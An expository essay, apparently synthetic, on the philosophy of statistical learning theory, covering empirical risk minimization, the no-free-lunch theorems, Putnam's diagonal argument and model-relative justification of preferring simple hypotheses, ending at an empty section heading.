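# Justifying learning methods relative to a model, and what this shows about preferring simple hypotheses

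## Learning methods, hypothesis classes and what a justification would have to show

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A docter who has seen a drug help many patients expects it to help the next one. Since David Hume in the eighteenth century, philosophers have asked what reason anyone has to trust such inferences, given that the unobserved cases could always turn out differently. Machine learning makes the question more precise because the inference is a fixed procedure that a computer carries out, and mathematicians can prove theorems about it. The main body of these theorems is statistical learning theory, which grew out of work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971 and a model of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984.

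A second old question, related to the first, is about simplicity. Scientists and philosophers have long recommended simple theories over complicated ones, a principle known as Occam's razor, and machine learning textbooks repeat the advice. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2024) asks whether the theorems support it, that is, whether preferring simplicity helps a learner make fewer errors or is only a matter of taste. Both questions depend on a few concepts, which one example can introduce.

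### A classification problem

Sterkenburg, in the 2025 sequel to *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, adapts an example from an older textbook. A conservation group wants to count the sea bass that swim through a narrow strait in a coastal river. It mounts an underwater camera there that photographs whatever moves, and it needs a way to tell the pictures of sea bass from the others. The group picks two features that software can measure, the relative size of the main object and the picture's average brightness. It scales both to run from 0 to 1, so each picture is a point in a square with sides of length one.

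These points are the *cases*, and the set of all possible cases is X. Each case has a *label*, which is 1 for sea bass and 0 for anything else. Because there are only two labels, the task is binary classification. The theory is the same whatever the subject matter. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) teaches the same set-up with papayas, where a case is a papaya's colour and softness and the label is whether it is tasty.

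A *hypothesis*, written h, is a single rule that assigns a label to every possible case. In the square, a hypothesis marks off a region and labels everything inside it 1. The simplest interesting kind divides the square with a straight line, with "sea bass" on one side and "something else" on the other. A curve can also divide the square, but with a more complicated border.

A *hypothesis class*, written H, is the set of hypotheses that a learner may choose from. It might contain only straight lines, quadratic curves (with straight lines as special cases), or polynomial curves of any degree. Philosophers often call such a class an inductive model, or just a *model*. Engineers tend to use "model" for a single trained system, which here counts as one hypothesis. From here on, "model" always means the hypothesis class.

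Volunteers label several days' worth of pictures by hand, which yields a *training sample* S of m labelled cases. A *learning method* is a procedure that takes data, and possibly a model, and returns a hypothesis. The theory concerns only this step from sample to hypothesis. It doesn't cover the choice of size and brightness as measures, although no method will separate sea bass from mullet if they look alike on both. Sterkenburg also sets aside how long the computation takes.

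### Where the data come from

A sample can support conclusions about future pictures only if the two are connected. Statistical learning theory connects them by assuming that the same probability distribution D, unknown to the learner, generates the labelled cases in both. D determines how often each combination of size and brightness occurs and how probable each label is for a given combination. The labels can be noisy. For example, perhaps seven in ten pictures with size 0.4 and brightness 0.6 show a sea bass. A hypothesis has to give all of these pictures the same label, so even the best one gets three in ten of them wrong. The version of the theory that matters here does not assume that the class contains a perfect hypothesis, or even that one exists.

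The theory also assumes that every case, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from this same D. Statisticians call this "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Both parts of this assumption can fail in the river. If a shoal passes and the camera takes twenty nearly identical pictures, those pictures are not independent. If the volunteers label pictures from June and the group does its counting in November, when the light and the mix of species have changed, the pictures no longer come from the same distribution. Sterkenburg reports that the statistician Peter Grünwald thinks the assumption may be quite realistic in some situations, while Glenn Shafer, another statistician, is more sceptical.

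For a philosopher, this is already a large assumption, because Hume questioned the belief that the future will resemble the past, and a fixed source of data is one way of stating that belief. But the theory places no restriction on D, so sea bass might occupy one corner of the square or a thousand scattered specks.

### True risk and empirical error

The group wants a hypothesis that will label new pictures correctly. The *true risk* of h is the probability that h mislabels a new case from the source:

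L_D(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y], where the labelled case (X, Y) comes from D.

Nobody can calculate this number, since nobody knows D. What the group can calculate is the *empirical error*, the share of the training sample that h mislabels:

L_S(h) = (number of pairs (x, y) in S with h(x) ≠ y) / m.

If the sample holds 200 pictures and a line puts 14 on the wrong side, the line's empirical error is 14/200, or 0.07. Both formulas give every mistake the same weight. A group that minds missing a sea bass more than counting a mullet as one would need a different measure of error, and the theorems would have to be about that measure.

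If the group chooses a hypothesis before looking at any data, then by the law of large numbers the observable empirical error of that hypothesis probably comes close to its unobservable true risk as the sample grows. But a learner chooses a hypothesis after looking at the sample, and it tends to choose one that looks good on that sample.

An extreme example of the danger is the hypothesis that gives each of the 200 training pictures the label the volunteers gave it and calls every other possible picture "something else". Its empirical error is zero, provided that no two identical points carry different labels. But new pictures will almost never match an old one exactly in both measurements, so the hypothesis will miss practically every new sea bass. If three pictures in ten show sea bass, its true risk is about 0.3. A milder form of this failure, called *overfitting*, is common. The learner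 picks a hypothesis that has adapted to accidents of the sample and does markedly worse on new cases than another hypothesis it could have picked.

### Empirical risk minimization and inductive bias

The most basic learning method in the theory is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. Given a class H and a sample S, it returns the hypothesis in H with the lowest empirical error, using any rule to break ties. Finding this hypothesis can be computationally hard, a problem the theory again does not address.

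ERM can't return anything until somebody specifies a hypothesis class, and what it returns depends heavily on that class. If the class is straight lines, the group gets the line that makes the fewest mistakes on the 200 pictures, perhaps 14. If the class is polynomial curves of any degree, the group gets a border that winds around every awkward point and makes no mistakes on the same pictures.

Many borders separate the same 200 points equally well but label the empty space between the points differently, and that is where new pictures will fall. The data alone therefore could not have determined which border to choose. Whatever makes a method favour some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well is its *inductive bias*. The term is not a criticism, since a method without such a bias would have no basis for labelling a new picture one way rather than the other. For ERM, the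 bias comes mostly from the hypothesis class. Choosing the class of straight lines, for example, rules out all crooked borders before any data are seen. The choice of features and the rule for breaking ties also contribute.

### The question of justification

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) compare ERM with a deliberately perverse method, anti-ERM, which takes the same class and sample but returns the hypothesis with the *highest* empirical error. They ask what reason there is to expect ERM to achieve lower true risk than anti-ERM. ERM's lower error on the sample does not answer this, since ERM minimizes that error by definition and true risk concerns new cases. ERM's past success does not settle much either, because inferring future success from it is another inductive inference.

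The standard way to test a hypothesis is to hold back some labelled pictures, run the method on the rest, and count the mistakes the chosen hypothesis makes on the held-back pictures. Because the hypothesis is fixed before the test begins, its error on those pictures is probably close to its true risk, assuming again that the pictures are drawn independently from a fixed source. But the test evaluates only one finished hypothesis. It gives the group no reason to choose one method over another before learning starts, and a bad result doesn't show what to try next.

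So a justification in the relevant sense applies to a method before we see the data. It has to connect the method to low true risk, and it can do so only with some probability, because an unlucky sample can always be full of untypical pictures. It should also give some indication of the range of sources D for which the connection holds.

On this last point, two standards are possible. An *absolute justification* is a reason to expect a method to do well in any situation. For the conservation group, it would guarantee few mistakes on new pictures however sea bass are distributed over the square. A *model-relative justification* is a proof that a method does about as well as the supplied model allows, whatever the source of the data. If the group supplies the straight lines, the proof guarantees a line nearly as good as the best one. If the best line mislabels a quarter of all pictures, a method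 that mislabels about a quarter satisfies the guarantee, but the group still has a poor fish counter. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who draw this distinction, hold that the first standard cannot be met and that many ordinary methods meet the second.

### What Occam's razor might mean

The razor is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea back to Aristotle's principle that nature does nothing in vain, which Isaac Newton later included in his rules of reasoning. "Simple" has never had one agreed meaning. The entry *Simplicity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from parsimony, which concerns the number of kinds of thing the theory postulates. The two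 often conflict. For example, astronomers who postulated Neptune added a planet but kept the laws of celestial mechanics simple. Learning theory adds another notion, the capacity of a hypothesis class, which is roughly how many patterns of labels the class can fit.

Sterkenburg distinguishes three readings of the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, each with different grounds, whatever "simple" means. On the *pragmatic* reading, simple hypotheses are convenient. A warden can draw a straight line on a chart and apply it with a pencil. Nobody disputes this, but it gives no reason to think that the line makes fewer mistakes.

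On the *ontological* reading, the razor is a claim about the world, or at least about the domain at hand. Newton took it this way when he remarked that "Nature is pleased with simplicity". In the river, it would mean that a nearly straight border divides sea bass from everything else. If so, a preference for lines will serve the group well. But an argument that justifies the preference this way has to assume that the domain is simple.

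On the *methodological* reading, the razor is a policy for learners, and preferring simplicity helps even if the world is not simple. Sea bass might have a very crooked border, but it could still be wise to start with lines when there are only 200 pictures, because so few points may not determine a crooked border reliably. Sterkenburg quotes Grünwald as saying that "a strategy cannot be true or false", only clever or stupid. The Stanford Encyclopedia also uses the term "methodological", but for the principle that scientists may rationally adopt the simpler theory to work with, which it says has to be justified on practical grounds. On Sterkenburg's reading, the razor likewise recommends a way of proceeding, but the recommendation is judged by predictive accuracy, so convenience alone would not justify it.

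In 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a related distinction between two razors that people in machine learning tend to conflate. Both favour the simpler of two hypotheses, but for different reasons, which Sterkenburg quotes. The first favours it because "simplicity is desirable in itself". The second applies when the two hypotheses have the same empirical error, and favours the simpler one because it is "likely to have lower generalization error", which is another name for true risk. If a line and a winding curve each mislabel 14 of the 200 pictures, the first razor favours the line just because it is simpler, and the second because it is likely to do better on the next thousand pictures.

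Domingos accepted the first razor, which belongs with the pragmatic reading, and rejected the second as a general principle. The second is a claim about accuracy, but it doesn't specify whether the advantage would come from a simple domain or a sound policy. It also compares single hypotheses, whereas Sterkenburg defends a policy for choosing a hypothesis class. The later sections test the methodological reading, which holds only if a preference for simplicity can help a learner reach low true risk without assuming in advance that the domain is simple.

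## Why no learning method can be justified without assumptions

The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that no learning method has an absolute justification. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published the best-known versions in the 1990s. He credits the computer scientist David Haussler with the name. Cullen Schaffer published a closely related result in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance".

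Researchers accept the mathematics but disagree about what it means. Wolpert concluded that all learning methods are equivalent, and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has described the theorems as "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a more modest conclusion. A very small example illustrates most of the argument.

### Three mornings of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the earlier bowls alone, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). Over three days there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN.

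A method specifies a guess for every possible past. On the first morning there is one possible past, because there are no data yet. On the second morning there are two (T or N), and on the third there are four (TT, TN, NT and NN). That makes seven pasts with two possible guesses for each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods.

Two of them, the *repeating* method and the *reversing* method, both guess T on the first morning. After that, the repeating method guesses whatever the previous bowl was, and the reversing method guesses the opposite. A method's error is the share of its three guesses that are wrong.

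| History | Repeating method guesses | Error | Reversing method guesses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | TTT | 0 | TNN | 2/3 |
| TTN | TTT | 1/3 | TNN | 1/3 |
| TNT | TTN | 2/3 | TNT | 0 |
| TNN | TTN | 1/3 | TNT | 1/3 |
| NTT | TNT | 2/3 | TTN | 2/3 |
| NTN | TNT | 1 | TTN | 1/3 |
| NNT | TNN | 2/3 | TTT | 2/3 |
| NNN | TNN | 1/3 | TTT | 1 |

The two methods do well in different histories, but each has error 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. The same is true of the other 126 methods.

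This is because, for any given method, exactly one history produces each pattern of right and wrong guesses. Take the pattern right, wrong, right. The method's first guess is fixed, so if it was right, we know what the first bowl was. That bowl determines the second guess, so if that guess was wrong, we know what the second bowl was, and the third bowl follows in the same way. The eight histories therefore match the eight patterns one to one. One pattern has no mistakes, three have one mistake, three have two and one has three.

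Averaged over the histories, the error of every method is

(1 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 8 = 1/2,

which is what a person would get by tossing a coin. The totals are plain facts about the methods, but the average involves a further step, because it gives each history the same weight. This amounts to putting a *uniform distribution* over the histories, with a probability of 1/8 for each.

### The theorem for classification

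Wolpert and Schaffer proved their result for classification, the kind of task the conservation group faces. Suppose a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are eight possible cases and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. If the training sample shows the labels of six cases, four labelings of the other two remain possible. Whatever hypothesis a method returns, it gets both unseen cases right under one of these labelings, exactly one case right under two, and neither right under the fourth. Its average error on the unseen cases, taken over the four labelings, is again 1/2.

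Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) generalize this count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose there are n possible cases and k possible labels, and the sample shows the labels of m cases. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ labelings agree with the sample. Each label is assigned to any given unseen case by exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those labelings, a share of 1/k.

In one example, a learner has to find a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. The rule "leave x unchanged" fits these observations, and most people would use it to answer 0. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, in arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 18, but it sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations. The same number of them, about 15 quintillion, give each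 of the 19 possible answers, so the observations alone do not favour 0.

The full theorem also allows noisy labels, so that a learning situation is a source D of the kind the previous section described. The number of possible cases is finite, and the theorem concerns the risk on cases outside the sample, written L_D∖S. For every method A and every sample size m that leaves some cases unseen,

E_D∼U E_S∼Dᵐ [ L_D∖S(A(S)) ] = 1/2.

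The inner average is over samples S drawn from D, as in ordinary learning theory. The outer average is over the sources themselves, using the uniform distribution U. U concerns only the labels, and the theorem holds no matter how often each case occurs.

Let p be the probability that an unseen case has label 1. A hypothesis that labels the case 1 is wrong with probability 1 − p, and one that labels it 0 is wrong with probability p. Under U, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so both hypotheses are wrong half the time on average. The sample can't change this, because it contains only the labels of other cases, and under U those labels carry no information about p.

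Wolpert measures risk only over cases outside the sample, while most of learning theory also includes those in it. This choice usually makes little difference to the theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a result of Roos and colleagues for cases with 40 yes-or-no features, where every combination is equally likely. With fewer than a million labelled cases, the two measures differ on average by less than about one part in a million.

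### Whether all methods are equivalent

Wolpert took the no-free-lunch theorem to mean that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". If so, we have no more reason to trust empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data, than anti-ERM, which picks the one with the most.

Wolpert (2021) makes the same point about cross-validation in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. Cross-validation is a standard procedure that tests several methods on held-back cases and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. Wolpert compares the two procedures when each must choose between a "majority" method, which gives all unseen cases the more common label in the sample, and an "anti-majority" method, which gives them the less common one.

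If every case has the same label, anti-cross-validation is wrong about every unseen case. The theorem then implies that it does better than coin-tossing on average over the other possible labelings. Cross-validation always gives the opposite answer in this example, ties aside, so it must do worse than coin-tossing on average over those same labelings.

Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that an average over all labelings, each with equal weight, describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Suppose someone gives every 100-day history of oatmeal the same probability, and the oatmeal is then tasty for 99 days in a row. Two histories remain, one ending in T and one in N, and they are still equally probable. However long the run, the probability this person gives to tasty oatmeal the next morning stays at one half. Unsurprisingly, all methods do equally badly in such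 a universe, and this tells us little about how they do anywhere else.

Schurz extends the argument to infinite sequences. The uniform distribution gives probability 1 to the set of sequences in which T and N are equally frequent in the long run, and also to the set of sequences that no computer program can generate. Someone who adopts it is therefore certain in advance that the world is irregular, so it is not a neutral assumption.

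One of Wolpert's replies is that some non-uniform distributions give the same result, which Rao and colleagues also found. But these distributions keep a certain symmetry, so the objection applies to them too.

Wolpert's main reply is that critics who say the real distribution isn't uniform haven't said what it is. Loosely speaking, as many distributions favour method A over method B as the reverse, so "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the actual distribution favours that algorithm. In 2021 he added that the theorems don't assume that the world follows a uniform distribution, or that such a distribution best expresses our ignorance. He regards them as a mathematical tool for comparing methods before making any assumptions.

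Some of Wolpert's critics accepted that they had to justify their assumptions about the world. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities, and that further testing of physical theories might eventually lead to a reasonable estimate of the true distribution. Wolpert can agree about the regularities, since he says himself that a non-uniform distribution is why some methods tend to do better in practice. But anyone who relies on past regularities is again generalizing from data, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies at this level too. Each learning problem becomes a single case, with its complete solution as the label. However many problems someone has already solved, the remaining possibilities divide equally among all solutions to the next one.

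A toy model of evolution illustrates this. Each creature has a fixed rule for responding to inputs and survives a day only if its response is correct. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance when a new input arrives on the fourth. This shows that past problems are a guide to future ones only for a learner who already has some bias, and that this bias cannot have come entirely from experience. It doesn't show that past problems are a bad guide, because this count also gives every possibility equal weight.

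Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the burden of justification falls on Wolpert, because his claim that all methods are equivalent depends on weighting all labelings equally. They add that averaging over distributions doesn't help, because he would still have to justify counting each distribution equally. The arithmetic supports this, since a method's expected error under any one distribution is a weighted average of its errors on the individual labelings. Averaging evenly over all distributions therefore gives every labeling the same weight, which leads back to the original theorem.

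They also question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to learning situations. If the probabilities are somebody's degrees of belief, making them equal requires a reason, and philosophers and statisticians have long rejected the idea that ignorance alone is such a reason. If the probabilities are physical chances, as some of Wolpert's remarks suggest, he would have to explain what kind of process produces learning situations at random.

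Wolpert's equivalence claim seems to fail without a defence of the weights. But this objection doesn't affect a weaker claim he made in 1992, that nobody can rule out a completely random universe a priori, and that a priori reasoning alone therefore can't tell us how to generalize. The weaker claim requires only that such a universe is possible, whereas the equivalence claim requires that all labelings count equally. The objection also gives no positive reason to prefer ERM to anti-ERM. That reason has to come from the guarantees in the next section, which are compatible with the theorem.

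### What remains without the uniform distribution

Sterkenburg and Grünwald replace the equivalence claim with a weaker one, that no data-only learning method is universal. A method is *data-only* if the sample alone determines which hypothesis it returns. For any such method, there is a learning situation in which it does badly while another data-only method does well. ERM becomes data-only only when someone specifies its hypothesis class.

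The statement matters because it holds for the standard problems in the field, though not for every learning problem one could invent. If only one source is possible, for example, some method is best for it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Wolpert's own framework becomes such a problem if the uniform distribution is part of the problem. There is then a single situation, in which nothing can be learned and every method is trivially as good as any other.

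The best-known version, in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, uses true risk over all cases, seen and unseen. For any data-only method A and any sample size m, if there are at least 2m possible cases, then there is a source D for which some hypothesis has true risk 0 but the hypothesis A returns has an expected true risk of at least 1/4.

The proof works by averaging over all labelings of 2m points. Suppose the conservation group has m = 200 labeled pictures, and pick any 400 points in the square. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to label them. For each labeling f, let D_f be the source that draws each of the 400 points with probability 1/400 and labels it as f does. There is no noise, so the hypothesis that agrees with f has true risk 0 under D_f.

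Now fix the 200 points that appear in the sample, without their labels. Some may appear more than once, so at least 200 of the 400 points are missing from the sample. Let x be a missing point, and sort the labelings into pairs that differ only at x. The two labelings in a pair produce the same training sample, so A returns the same hypothesis for both. That hypothesis labels x correctly under one labeling and wrongly under the other. A is therefore wrong about x under half of all labelings.

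This is true of every missing point, and the missing points make up at least half of the probability. So the average true risk is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The argument works for any choice of the 200 points, which means that the bound still holds when we average over samples:

(1 / 2²ᵐ) × Σ_f E_S∼D_fᵐ [ L_D_f(A(S)) ] ≥ 1/4.

If the expected true risk averaged over the labelings is at least 1/4, then it is at least 1/4 for at least one labeling. The source corresponding to that labeling is the one needed to prove the theorem.

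The proof gives all labelings equal weight, as Wolpert does, but only to show that a bad labeling exists, so it doesn't assume that the labelings are equally probable. Similarly, if the average height in a room is 1.7 metres, somebody there is at least that tall, however likely we are to meet each person.

The bound is 1/4 only because the argument uses 2m points. With 20,000 points instead of 400, a sample of 200 leaves out at least 99 per cent of the points, and the same argument gives a bound of 0.495. Because true risk can't exceed 1, an expected risk of at least 1/4 over samples also means that the risk is at least 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7.

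The bad source in the theorem depends on the method and the sample size, so a different sample size may have a different bad source. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method that eventually reaches the lowest possible risk on every source. But no sample size is large enough for all sources, so the group couldn't know in advance how many pictures to label.

A method that ignores the sample and always returns f succeeds where A fails, but it doesn't learn anything. ERM with a small class that contains f would also do well, and it does use the data. So other methods can learn from the bad source, even though A is unsuited to it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the theorem also applies to ERM once a particular class is built in. Methods that penalize complexity also need a restrictive model, and Sterkenburg points to a parallel result for them.

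### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, which uses no averages and no probabilities over possible worlds. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which he took to be a search for a universal formal method of inductive inference. His argument concerns a learner who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and predicts each before it appears.

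For any method that a computer can carry out, we can build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we run the method on the sequence so far and add the opposite of what it predicts, so the method is wrong every time. The sequence is still perfectly regular, because a short program that contains the method generates it. For example, the repeating method from the oatmeal example first guesses T, so the sequence starts with N. It then guesses N, so the next entry is T. The result is NTNTNT…, an obvious pattern that the reversing method predicts without error from the second day on.

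*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the argument as a conflict between two conditions on a universal method that predicts with probabilities. The method should eventually predict every computable sequence correctly, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both. At each step, a computable method gives one of the two possible outcomes a probability of at most 1/2, and a computable rule can always pick that outcome. The rule generates a computable sequence on which the method's predictions never settle on the truth.

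A method can meet one condition without meeting the other. A weighted average of all computable predictors learns every computable sequence, but no computer can calculate it. Even this average relies on the assumption that some program generates the sequence, and it may fail if none does.

Putnam's argument produces, for each method, one sequence on which that method fails. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, asks how widespread failure is and how methods compare. By his simplest standard, a method succeeds on a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on. There are uncountably many infinite sequences, but any method succeeds on only countably many of them, meaning that those could be listed one after another. Once a method has stopped making mistakes, the rest of the sequence is whatever the method predicts, so the opening stretch determines everything that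 follows. There are only countably many finite opening stretches, so there are only countably many sequences on which the method succeeds.

A more lenient standard allows mistakes to continue forever as long as their share shrinks to zero. Every method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. Belot shows that the successes are still rare in a topological sense, which he explains with a game. Two players take turns extending a sequence by as many entries as they like. One wants the method to succeed on the sequence, and the other wants it to fail. The player who wants failure can always win. On each turn she adds a block of entries that the method gets wrong, at least as long as everything before it. After each of her turns, at least half of the predictions so far have been wrong, so the share of mistakes never shrinks to zero.

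This kind of rarity is not a probability. If nature produced only constant sequences, the repeating method would do very well, however small the set of sequences on which it succeeds. A learner therefore can't use Belot's comparison of sizes, or the count of oatmeal histories, to work out how often to expect failure.

He also proves two results about pairs of methods, and both hold under either standard. One is that every method has an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction and never succeeds on the same sequence as the original. For example, after the first day, the reversing method is the twin of the repeating method. The repeating method learns the sequences that eventually become constant, and the reversing method learns those that eventually alternate. A method and its twin can also both fail, as these two do on TTNNTTNN…, where each is right about half the time.

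The other result is that no method is best. For any method and any countable list of sequences, another method learns every sequence on the list and every sequence the original learns. Under the stricter standard, the new method starts by predicting as the original does. After a mistake, it switches to predicting from the first sequence on the list that fits the data so far. After another mistake it switches back, and so on. If the original method would eventually stop making mistakes on a sequence, or if the sequence is on the list, the switching eventually stops. If the original method is computable and a single program can generate the whole list, the new method is computable too.

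Adding a sequence that a method fails on, such as Putnam's, to the list is enough to improve the method. Some methods are therefore strictly better than others whatever the sequence turns out to be, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that this goes against the claim that all methods are equivalent. But Putnam's construction also defeats the improved method if it is computable, so the improvements never end. Each improvement also depends on a list that somebody has to choose before the data arrive.

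## How a method can be justified relative to a chosen model

The no-free-lunch theorems concern data-only methods, and empirical risk minimization (ERM) is a data-only method only once someone supplies a hypothesis class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald base their answer to the sceptical reading of the theorems on this fact.

### One input or two

A data-only method is a function of the sample alone, while a *model-dependent* method is a function of both the sample and a model. ERM is model-dependent, so we can write it as ERM(S, H), where S is the sample and H is the model. If the group chooses straight lines as H, it gets one data-only method, and if it chooses quadratic curves, it gets another. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to both of these methods, but not to ERM without a chosen H, because that is not yet a rule from data to hypotheses.

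The absolute standard of justification is appropriate for data-only methods, but none of them meets it. For model-dependent methods, the appropriate standard is the model-relative one, which only some of them meet.

The distinction has a precedent in philosophy. Samir Okasha denies that there are general rules of inductive inference, yet he accepts the Bayesian procedure for revising beliefs. He sees no conflict because a rule of induction would determine what to believe from the data alone, while the result of the Bayesian procedure also depends on the person's prior beliefs.

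### Bayesian learning

In Bayesian learning, the user supplies a set of probabilistic rules, each of which assigns every possible case a probability of having label 1. The user also supplies a *prior*, which distributes probability over the rules. The rules with a positive prior make up the model, so in this setting alone the model consists of probabilistic rules rather than plain hypotheses. A common choice is logistic regression, where each rule computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a number between 0 and 1.

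The method multiplies each rule's prior probability by the probability that the rule gave to the observed labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These new probabilities are the *posterior*. The method then averages the rules' probabilities for each label, weighting each rule by its posterior probability, and returns the hypothesis that gives every case its more probable label.

Suppose the conservation group considers only two borders, a line and a curve, and assumes that the right one mislabels one picture in five. It gives the line a prior probability of 0.7 and the curve 0.3. On ten labelled pictures, the line makes four mistakes and the curve makes two. Each extra mistake makes the observed labels four times less probable (0.2 in place of 0.8), so the curve becomes 16 times more probable relative to the line. Its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.87, and the method uses the curve's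 label wherever the borders disagree. A group that started with 0.98 for the line would still have 0.75 for it after the same ten pictures, and would use the line's label instead.

The guarantees we can prove for this method depend on how we interpret the prior. On the *subjective* view, the prior states the user's actual beliefs, which an observer could find out by offering bets. The method is then optimal in the sense that no other method has a lower expected risk calculated from those beliefs. But this guarantee is weak, because it holds even if the user's beliefs are absurd. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that strict subjective Bayesians don't justify the method by its performance at all, because they regard it as the only coherent way to combine beliefs with data.

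Most practitioners take a *pragmatic* view. They assume that the true rule is somewhere in the model, but they choose the prior for easy computation or to limit the damage in the worst case. In logistic regression, for instance, the usual prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, regardless of what the user believes about the problem. Many theorems show that, under weak conditions on the model, there are priors for which the posterior concentrates around the true rule as data accumulate, whichever rule in the model that is. The true risk of the returned hypothesis then approaches the lowest achievable risk. This guarantee requires the true rule to be in the model, but holds whatever the user believes about the individual rules.

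### A bound for empirical risk minimization

ERM requires less. Its user doesn't have to think that any hypothesis in the class is true, only that at least one has a risk far enough below 1/2 to be useful. Suppose the class H is finite, with |H| members, and the group fixes it before seeing any data. Let h* be the member with the lowest true risk. Then, for every source D,

E_S∼Dᵐ [ L_D(ERM(S, H)) ] ≤ L_D(h*) + √( ln|H| / (2m) ).

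The expectation is over samples of m cases. L_D(h*), the loss of the best hypothesis, is the approximation error, and the amount by which ERM's loss exceeds it is the estimation error. The square root, here called the *margin*, is an upper bound on the average estimation error.

This is hard to prove because ERM chooses its hypothesis after the data are in, so the law of large numbers for a single hypothesis doesn't apply directly. The proof therefore starts with a hypothesis fixed in advance, then works out how much weaker the guarantee becomes when the hypothesis is chosen using the data.

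For each h in the class, let g(h) = L_D(h) − L_S(h). This gap measures how much better h looks on the sample than it really is. For a fixed h the gap is zero on average, and a result of Wassily Hoeffding's implies that large gaps are rare. In the form we need, it holds for every number η > 0 that

E[ exp(η m g(h)) ] ≤ exp(η² m / 8).

The exponential gives large positive gaps so much weight that this average can stay small only if such gaps are very rare.

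Now let ĥ be the hypothesis that ERM returns. We can't know beforehand which one it will be. But exp(η m g(ĥ)) is one of the terms in the sum of exp(η m g(h)) over all members of the class, and all the terms are positive, so it can't be larger than the sum. Therefore

E[ exp(η m g(ĥ)) ] ≤ Σ_h E[ exp(η m g(h)) ] ≤ |H| exp(η² m / 8).

This is the step where the size of the class enters. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. We can therefore move the expectation inside, take logarithms and divide by ηm, which gives

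E[ g(ĥ) ] ≤ ln|H| / (ηm) + η/8.

The inequality holds for every positive η, so we can choose η = √(8 ln|H| / m), which minimizes the right-hand side and makes it √(ln|H| / (2m)). On average, the chosen hypothesis's true error exceeds its error on the sample by at most this margin.

So far the argument works for any method that picks from H. The last step uses the definition of ERM. Since ĥ has the lowest empirical error in the class, L_S(ĥ) ≤ L_S(h*). And since h* doesn't depend on the sample, its empirical error is on average equal to its true risk. Hence

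E[ L_D(ĥ) ] = E[ L_S(ĥ) ] + E[ g(ĥ) ] ≤ L_D(h*) + √( ln|H| / (2m) ).

The proof requires nothing of D except that the cases come from it independently. The table gives the margin for three sizes of class.

| Hypotheses in the class | 200 pictures | 10,000 pictures | 1,000,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 0.026 | 0.0026 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | over 1 | 0.19 | 0.019 |

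Making the class a thousand times larger widens the margin only a little, because the margin depends on the class's size only through its logarithm. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, a number with 302 digits, 10,000 pictures still give a margin of 0.19. The same pictures give a margin of 0.59 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, which makes the bound worthless, since tossing a coin already achieves a risk of 1/2. Similar bounds exist for many infinite classes, such as all straight lines, with a measure of capacity in place of ln|H|.

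If the best of 1,000 lines mislabels 25 per cent of all pictures, the line that ERM finds from 10,000 pictures will mislabel at most 26.9 per cent on average.

Sterkenburg has two reservations about such bounds. First, they cover every possible source, including very strange ones, so they can be far too pessimistic for a source that people would actually meet. Second, they describe an average over all the samples the group might have drawn, so it doesn't strictly follow that the line the group got from its actual sample is probably close to the best one.

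Reaching that conclusion takes a further step, for which Sterkenburg mentions two approaches from classical statistics. Following Ronald Fisher, the group could argue that either its line is close to the best or something exceptional happened in the sampling, and then dismiss the second possibility. Following Jerzy Neyman, it could adopt a policy of relying on such results, knowing that the policy will mislead it in only a small share of cases. Sterkenburg accepts guarantees of this kind as a justification without settling how this last step should go.

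### Maximizing the error instead

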